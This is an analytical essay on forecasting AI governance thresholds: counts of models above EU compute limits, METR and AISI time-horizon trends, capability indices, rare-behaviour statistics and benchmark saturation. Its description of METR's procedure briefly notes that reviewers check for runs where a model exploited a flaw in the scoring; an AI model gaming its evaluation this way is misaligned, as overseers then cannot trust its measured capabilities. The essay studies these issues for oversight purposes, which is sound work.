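Epoch AI forecasts 80 models above 10^26 "by 2028", and Kumar and Manning forecast 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI appears to mean the start of the year, so the two dates are about a year apart. At matching dates, the forecasts are close through 2026 and then diverge. Epoch AI expects 10 models against Kumar and Manning's 7 at the end of 2025, 30 against 24 at the end of 2026, and 80 against 47 at the end of 2027.

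Much of the gap comes from differences in projected compute growth. In Epoch AI's forecast, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year. In Kumar and Manning's, total compute grows 4.1-fold, but the share used for training falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, so training compute grows only about threefold that year. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that estimates of this share vary widely. Another Epoch AI model puts it at 90% in 2024, falling to 70% in 2028.

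The forecasts also have different starting points. Kumar and Manning take the largest model of 2024 to be GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI's investment forecast starts from the cost of leading clusters in early 2025, such as the one that trained Grok-3. Grok-3 was the first model in Epoch's data above 10^26 operations.

The forecasts also differ in how they account for limited resources. In Kumar and Manning's simulation, a fixed budget restricts the number of models. Epoch AI projects the number of models separately, then checks whether enough electricity would be available. Its early scenarios needed too much electricity, so it reduced the investment they assumed.

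Both forecasts probably undercount models far below the frontier, because the database includes only notable ones. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, where the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, according to The Stack. Only 84 of them were both notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more at two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 10^25 will be that far below the frontier by the end of 2028, so the true number of models above that threshold could be several times 165.

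Other errors inflate the counts. Some of the models will never be offered in the EU, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. A committee that needs a workload forecast should ask for the number of models with legal duties in its own jurisdiction, which neither forecast provides.

### What the counts show so far

Epoch AI has also published a list, ending in mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, plus 22 that it cannot rule out. Kumar and Manning's median forecast rises from 23 models at the end of 2024 to 45 at the end of 2025, which would put it at about 34 in mid-2025, close to Epoch AI's count of 33.

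Epoch AI rates only nine of the list's 33 compute estimates as high-precision. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, wrongly placing the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

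There is much less to compare at 10^26. Only two models on the list have estimates above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. The list also ends before the first date in either forecast.

Later evidence casts doubt on some of the assumptions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before, whereas Epoch AI's median scenario assumes the number grows 18% a year. Epoch AI has attributed past drops mostly to late reporting. The AI Index also reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, close to the slower of Kumar and Manning's two growth rates.

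The largest runs are harder to interpret. In September 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. But the largest run it knew of was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, barely above its estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3 in February 2025. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 3 would have produced a run of about 6 × 10^27 by September 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing the information needed to estimate it. The AI Index reports that the most capable systems are now the least transparent, so a committee can't tell from public data which explanation is right.

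### How quickly a fixed line falls behind

If the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, it grows tenfold in 12 × log 10 / log g months. This is about 17 months for fivefold annual growth, and 20 months for fourfold and 15 for sixfold, the ends of Epoch AI's interval. In under two years, the largest run would therefore be ten times the size of a threshold set at today's largest run.

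The Commission wants a European standard to take four years. In that time, the largest training run would become 625 times as large if it grew fivefold a year, 256 times as large at fourfold growth, and about 1,300 times as large at sixfold growth. A committee could therefore be confident that its compute threshold would be out of date but have little idea what should replace it.

A threshold can instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that, every three months, covers any new model trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest existing one. They forecast a median of 14 to 16 such models in each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that all fall between 6 and 35. The median is 6 to 8 a year with a threshold of about a third of the largest run, and 20 to 24 with a threshold of about a thirtieth.

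This stability largely follows from the method. Let T be the year's training compute and s the share used by the largest run, so that the run's size is sT. Models within a factor of ten of it receive about 0.9T. If their sizes are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average one is 0.39 times as large as the largest. The number of models in the band is then roughly

0.9T / (0.39 × sT) = 2.3 / s.

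T cancels out, so the count doesn't depend on how fast compute grows. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range for s, the largest run's share, is about 0.16, which gives 15 models, in line with their simulation. If that share doubled, the count would halve.

A committee considering a relative threshold therefore needs a forecast of how concentrated the industry will be. Past counts are only a loose guide. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's scenarios for 2030 range from 3 to 56 such models. Under a relative threshold, a model can also drop out of scope when competitors build larger ones, even if it is as dangerous as before.

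### How well compute stands in for capability

A forecast of how many models will exceed a compute threshold is of limited use if the threshold covers the wrong models. This could happen partly because better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress makes a given amount of compute 2.8 times as effective each year. At that rate, a developer can match the performance of an earlier model trained with 10^25 operations using only 10^24 after about 27 months. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, which would make the wait about 47 and 17 months respectively.

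As training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed threshold, which gives a committee a reason to raise it. But better algorithms give models below the threshold capabilities that once required more compute, which is a reason to lower it. No single compute threshold can keep constant both the number of models covered and the level of capability at which coverage begins.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that extra compute will matter less and less. They compare a developer whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with one who always spends $1,000. Under standard scaling laws, the gap in their models' prediction error widens at first, then narrows as extra compute brings smaller gains. A compute threshold would then be worse at separating more capable models from less capable ones. The evidence is mixed. The best models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the leading models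 on a benchmark, but data on models of a fixed size are inconclusive. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether the result holds for models that learn from their own synthetic data or through reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error, usually after its main training. The EU's total includes this compute, but it may be small relative to the gain in capability. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, together with DeepSeek-V3, the model it was made from. It also notes that EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. The published counts could therefore stay the same while the models in them become much more capable.

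Developers can also use compute after training, by having a model reason for longer or try a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a capability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but might need only 10^24 with enough compute at the time of use. None of the three threshold regimes Ansari reviews, in the EU, the US and the UK, counts the compute used to run a model.

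Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If the small model's compute total excludes the compute used for the larger model, a capable model can stay far below the threshold.

Finally, a developer could deliberately stop training at 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that regulation could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but neither forecast includes this effect. Outsiders would struggle to notice it, because their compute estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, far more than the gap between such a model and the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that regulators cannot independently check the compute that developers report or detect a training run split up to avoid reporting.

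### The case for a first filter

Compute has practical advantages that a better measure of danger may lack. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, lists three: there are fairly authoritative ways to measure compute, developers can estimate it before training, and data centre operators may be able to verify it. The advantage of an estimate before training is hard to replace, because test results arrive only after a model exists, too late for any duty that applies during training. The report still advises against using compute alone, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the threshold value.

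Defenders such as Heim and Koessler, whose argument Kumar and Manning endorse, want to use compute only to select models for further scrutiny. Most of the objections are weaker against that use. Selecting harmless models does little harm if the next assessment takes little effort. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and a higher threshold makes that more likely, so there must also be a way to select models below the threshold. The Commission has the power to designate such models, which matters most in biology, where Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP and found none.

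A filter still fails if it selects more models than anyone can examine. The chairs who drafted the EU's Code of Practice have warned about this, saying in a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* that they wrote its safety and security chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list already came from 12 developers, though some of those developers may not sell in the EU.

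The number of covered models somewhat overstates the workload. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the Code, a provider that shows its most capable model is safe has little extra work to do for smaller models with similar safeguards. The number of providers is therefore a better measure of the workload, and Epoch AI names it as a priority for future forecasting.

According to the same talk, the chairs have publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10^26. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany also wanted it raised, to ease the burden on their own companies. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although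 tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

Suppose an authority can supervise 40 models. Kumar and Manning's intervals imply a less than 5% chance that a threshold of 10^26 will cover more than 40 released models by the end of 2026. Their median forecast for the end of 2027 is 47, so the authority would probably need more staff, lighter duties for the less risky models or another increase in the threshold before then.

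## Forecasting when models will reach a capability level

Using a capability threshold requires a forecast of when models will cross it, and they do not cross it at a fixed amount of compute. Forecasters can extend a measured trend, or predict a test score from compute or from a general index of capability. They can also estimate from a small sample how often a model will do something rare, which is useful because a model can fail every trial in a short test and still have the capability.

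### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known trends in the field. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

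1. **Human times.** Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it has no reliable times and relies on estimates.
2. **Model runs.** The model attempts each task six times with the help of software tools. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring.
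3. **The curve.** METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.
4. **The trend.** It plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential. The result is a doubling time.

The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is shorter, at H × 4^(−1/b), which is a quarter of H if b is 1.

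An exponential curve fit the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR decided against a curve that levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and small differences in the data would have produced very different ceilings.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge. As METR (2026) stressed, it is not the length of time a model can work on its own. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so a committee can't use the trend in software tasks to predict when models will reach a biology threshold.

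### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon doubles every D days, the time it takes to grow from today's level H0 to a threshold H* is

t = D × log2(H*/H0).

Suppose a committee sets a threshold at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the best model has a horizon of 16 hours. The horizon must grow tenfold, which is 3.32 doublings. In January, METR (2026) published three doubling times, each from a fit with a different start date.

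| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 14 months (12–18) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

The brackets show METR's confidence interval, which accounts for random variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs. The interval spans about six months for the fit that starts in 2023, but changing the starting year moves the forecast date by almost twelve months. A committee that saw only one fit and its interval would think the date much more certain than it is.

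The disagreement matters less to a committee that wants an early quantile, such as the 10th percentile in the earlier example. If the committee gives the fit since 2024 at least a 10% chance of being right, its 10th percentile can't be later than about ten months, even if it thinks the slower fits are more likely.

The starting point is also uncertain. Sixteen hours was a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. If the true figure was 32 hours, models would reach the threshold one doubling earlier, or three to six months depending on the fitted trend.

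The forecast also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which brings the date of a tenfold increase forward by almost four months. The time horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while an estimate for GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had measured how long humans take for only five of the 31 longest tasks. The table also predates a correction in March, when METR (2026) lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less, so the corrected doubling times would be slightly longer.

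*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, suggests that a committee should worry more about errors in the horizons than in the doubling time. Varying the treatment of the human times never changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a doubling time of 131 days, that shift is equivalent to about five months of growth. The error cancels out if the committee defines its threshold on the same set of tasks, with the same human times, because the measured horizon (H0) and the threshold (H*) then shift together. "160 hours on task suite B" is therefore a safer threshold than "a month of human work".

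### What happened to a forecast made this way

When trends differ, forecasters can combine them into a distribution. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, she writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), but she set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than twice the longest when she made the forecast. By 5 March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative.

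The new estimate was weak evidence, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

METR has since added much longer tasks and published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this task length is close to the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, although the tasks have changed since she made it.

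On these figures, reaching 160 hours would take two more doublings, or a little over seven months. Counting from Astra's release in September 2026, that would be April 2027. The older doubling times, counted from the spring of 2026, give early 2027, mid-2027 or early 2028. The new data therefore support the shorter doubling times.

### Cyber capability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same approach for cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. To keep models comparable, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It warns that, because of this limit, the results understate what the newest models can do.

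In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, counted from late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

A tenfold increase in the horizon takes 27 months if the doubling time is 8 months, and 16 months if it is 4.7. The estimated time to a tenfold increase therefore changed by 11 months in a single quarter. AISI had good reason to think its February fit was stable, since leaving out any one model changed the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which moves the tenfold date by two months at most. But this check tests only whether the trend depends on one past model, not whether the next model will follow the trend.

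AISI states that its results do not show when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well the skills it measured would work against defended systems. To set a threshold from a time horizon, a committee needs a separate argument about which tasks an attacker must complete.

Company risk tiers give a rougher measure of speed. In its system card of 5 February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber as a precaution. Astra received a "Critical" rating, the next level up, about seven months later, on 1 September. The developers in the earlier example needed ten months to install safeguards, so a warning at "High" would have come about three months too late.

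One interval can't establish a rate, particularly when its starting point was precautionary. The steps between levels may also differ in size across fields. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has now released its first model at "High" for AI self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Adding seven months to predict when a model will reach "Critical" in that field would be a guess.

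### Predicting a score from compute

A scaling law describes how a model's prediction error falls as training compute C grows:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−a).

E is the error that remains however much compute the developer uses, while A and a come from fitting the curve to a series of small models. The forecaster extends the curve to a larger model and converts the predicted error into a test score, using a second curve fitted to models already tested. The developer can do this before training the large model, which gives a committee earlier warning than any test result.

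To forecast a date, the forecaster also needs the growth rate of effective compute, which combines growth in training compute with improvements in algorithms. Suppose a developer extrapolates from its small models that a score of 80% requires 1,000 times the effective compute of its current model. If training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms make it 2.8 times as effective each year, effective compute grows 14-fold a year and the wait is 31 months. Using the range of estimates for algorithmic progress given earlier, from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, the wait is between 25 and 38 months.

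Converting predicted error into a test score is the weakest step. On a hard test, every small model may score close to zero, so there is no trend to fit. Reinforcement learning and additional computation when the model is used can also raise scores without changing the error that the scaling law predicts.

### Predicting a score from a general index

A general index avoids the need for compute data. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, so that forecasters can compare models that took different tests. The model behind such an index is another logistic curve:

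Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and k is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. With scores from enough models, a forecaster can estimate D and k for a test, then calculate the C needed for a given score.

Epoch AI puts growth in the best ECI score at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For example, if the best model scores 30% on a test, the threshold is 80% and k is 0.2, the index must rise by 11.2 points, which takes just under ten months at the slower rate and about eight at the faster. The estimate is more sensitive to the test's curve, which k describes, than to this difference in growth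 rates. If k is 0.15, going from 30% to 80% takes 13 months at 14 points a year.

An index can also predict time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Growth of 14 points a year then implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's data. This match is limited confirmation, because the rule comes from the models in METR's own sample. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, provided a better test. He used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the strongest models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, and METR's longer tasks gave a similar result.

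The index's margin of error matters over short periods. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans nearly seven points, or about six months of progress at 14 points a year. Like any general score, the index can also miss a dangerous specialised model.

### Predicting rare behaviour from a small sample

Testers often need to know whether a model can do something it has never done in a test. If they run the model n times and never see the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 3,000 runs, that upper limit is 0.1%, or about 1,000 occurrences in a million uses.

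Estimates are even less certain when a test is too expensive to run many times. AISI has built two "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into and take over step by step. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the harder range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model that failed all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, so a standard shouldn't treat ten failures as proof that a model lacks a capability.

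An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in m attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^m. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. This formula assumes independent attempts, which is only partly true. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help mainly with the mixed tasks.

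A more ambitious approach uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics with which engineers estimate floods larger than any on record. For a given prompt, a developer can often calculate the probability that the model will produce a particular harmful answer, even if it is far too small to observe. The developer does this for a sample of prompts and looks at how the highest probability grows as the sample gets larger. If the upper tail has a suitable shape, the highest probability among N prompts follows

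−ln p_max = c × N^(−v),

where c and v come from the sample. In an invented example, the worst of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing the answer, and the worst of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The logarithm has halved with ten times as many prompts. If that continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts has a 1% chance and the worst of a million has a 10% chance. Ordinary testing of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly have found nothing.

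The extrapolation fails if real users' prompts differ from the testers', and especially if attackers search for prompts that produce bad outputs instead of sending random ones. It also covers only one existing model under heavier use. To forecast when models will cross a threshold, a developer would have to repeat the measurement on successive models and extend the trend in the results.

### When a trend breaks

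Extrapolation assumes that whatever produced past growth will continue, and that assumption failed in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April of that year, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A forecaster using the earlier trend would have expected the progress made over the next year to take almost 23 months.

This source of growth may run out, which is one reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began as a small part of training, so developers could expand it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share of that compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which depends on investment, chips and electricity.

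Another reason is that the trends come from tasks with answers a computer can check. METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

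Data from real work are mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks inside the company. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve drawn through each month's two success rates gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling time of five months. The 80% horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes, and at that rate it would take 19 months to double.

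The 80% figures are rough, because they lie far below the task lengths OpenAI reported. OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as models improved. But Naam also estimates 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He calculates that extrapolating from benchmarks overstates these horizons 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. A committee that needs reliable performance in real conditions should therefore expect a later date than the benchmark trend implies and state the success rate in its threshold.

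The argument for expecting faster progress is that AI now speeds up AI research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying this. According to their report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and they attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance. They saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, though they were not confident that they had identified every potential bottleneck.

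Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

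The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 with the treatment of the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Naam argues that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A committee wants to know when the first developer will cross the threshold, so the estimate of 1.4 for several companies is more relevant than Anthropic's 1.9.

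A 1.9-fold acceleration may cross one threshold but not another. It is far below the fivefold acceleration in Anterola and colleagues' definition, but Cotra thinks Anthropic has probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from well-specified tests, while the evidence for slower progress comes from real work and from judgement, so both findings may be right. A committee whose threshold is a score on a checkable test should give most weight to the faster fits. If the threshold is reliable unsupervised work, the committee needs a trend measured on such work, which OpenAI's seven months of data begin to provide.

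How much the argument matters depends on how far away the threshold is. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r),

where D is the length of the first. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and a first doubling of 131 days.

| Each doubling takes | To 160 hours | To 16,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 13 months | 28 months |
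| The same time | 14 months | 43 months |
| 20% more time than the last | 18 months | 111 months |

For the nearer threshold, the three assumptions give dates within five months of each other, a smaller difference than the choice of fit window makes. For the 16,000-hour threshold, about eight years of one person's work, the dates differ by almost seven years. A committee can reasonably put a date on the next tier, but any date for a tier several steps away mainly reflects an assumption about whether growth will speed up or slow down.

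Pauses are harder to model. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. If every leading developer stopped training, that would delay the crossing of the threshold by roughly the length of the pause, or less if research continued. If only one stopped, a competitor might cross first at almost the original date.

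A trend based on public release dates leaves out models that a company has finished training but not released. METR's study of Anthropic covered three such models, whose training ended between July and October 2026. A committee that wants its safeguards to apply inside the company therefore needs an earlier date than the trend gives.

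## Forecasting how long a test will remain informative

A standard that names a test depends on that test still separating safe models from unsafe ones when the standard applies. Models have recently mastered difficult new tests within months, so a committee needs to forecast how long the test will remain informative as well as when models will cross the threshold.

### When a test stops being informative

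Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its scores no longer reliably distinguish the top models and those scores are close to the highest attainable. If the top models are tied well below that ceiling, the test has only stagnated, and a new type of model may make it informative again. To measure saturation, they compare the best score, s1, with the fifth best, s5:

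R = (s1 − s5) / SE, and index = e^(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the difference chance alone would produce. An index near 1 means the top models are indistinguishable. Of 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation.

The index depends heavily on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 94% on a 500-question test and the fifth best scores 90%. The index is then 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the formula used 500 instead of its square root, the index would be 0.004, which is in the lowest category. A committee that wanted to use this index to retire tests would have to choose the formula's settings in advance.

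A test that can no longer rank the best models can still show which models exceed a threshold. If a standard requires safeguards above 60% and the five best models all score 95%, the test still shows that all five need safeguards and that a model scoring 40% does not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly notes that a saturated benchmark can still serve as a coarse filter. However, the test can no longer support a higher risk tier, because leading models fail so few of its questions (about two each, if they score 95% on a 43-question test).

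### Fitting an S-curve

The best score on a test tends to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. The simplest curve with this shape is

S(t) = U / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))),

where U is the highest attainable score, m is the month when the best score reaches half of U, and r is the speed of the rise. Rearranging gives

ln(S / (U − S)) = r(t − m),

so once the forecaster has fixed U, the transformed scores should lie on a straight line. The forecast takes four steps:

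1. Record the best score to date after each new model, using the same questions and test conditions.
2. Estimate U from the share of questions with wrong answers or faulty scoring.
3. Fit the line and extend it to the score at which the test stops being useful.
4. Repeat with other plausible values of U and r to get an interval.

In an invented example, the best score has risen from 10% to 25% in six months. The table shows how the forecast depends on the ceiling and on the definition of saturation.

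| Ceiling (U) | Months until the best score is 90% | Months until it is within 5 points of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 22 |
| 95% | 21 | 21 |
| 90% | Never | 20 |

A committee should define saturation relative to the highest score achievable on a test, given its faulty questions. If it uses a fixed score of 90%, a modest number of faulty questions could prevent any model from reaching that score, and the test could remain in force indefinitely after it stops being informative.

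For a new test with only one score, a forecaster can use the growth rate of a general capability index such as Epoch AI's. If the index gains 14 points a year and the test's steepness k is 0.2, as in the earlier example, the best score takes about 25 months to go from 5% to 95% of the ceiling. The method assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by the index's developers, acknowledges that this assumption is untrue.

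Estimating a test's maximum score by fitting a curve to past results is risky. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the best scores on five benchmarks, with only seven to ten data points for each. For MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the fitted ceiling was 94%. This agrees well with an audit that found errors in 6.49% of MMLU's questions, cited in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025). But for HumanEval, a programming test, the fitted ceiling was an impossible 104%, and for two mathematics tests a straight line fitted better than any S-curve.

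Time horizons have no natural ceiling. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and found that growth had begun to slow on 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its value on that date. GPT-5, released two months later, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve implies a plateau of no more than about five hours. In March 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Ge and colleagues meant only to show that the data could not rule out a plateau, not to make a rigorous forecast.

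### How wide the interval should be

The speed of the rise is usually a larger source of error than the ceiling. One way to set the interval is to look at how far past forecasts missed. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best scores on several benchmarks a year later, and Epoch AI published the results. The last column compares the actual rise with the median forecast, after the transformation above with a ceiling of 100%.

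| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.9 |

If errors of this size applied to the hypothetical test with a 95% ceiling, the 21-month estimate would become a range of roughly 11 to 30 months. Four benchmarks in a single year are limited evidence for a range, but even 30 months is well short of the four years the Commission wants a standard to take. The largest error was in cybersecurity, where a committee is most likely to want a threshold.

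### How long recent tests lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI found errors in 40% of the original problems and released a corrected set of 43 in June 2026. The errors put the ceiling on the original version near 60%. Rescaled to that ceiling, the starting score was about 8%, so correcting the errors explains little of the rise.

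ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive environments, was used up even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, on the harness (the software that presents tasks to a model and gives it tools) that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. Extending a line through the transformed March and July scores would have given a forecast of 60% to 70% for early September. The method can therefore work over a few weeks, though this forecast would have rested on only two points.

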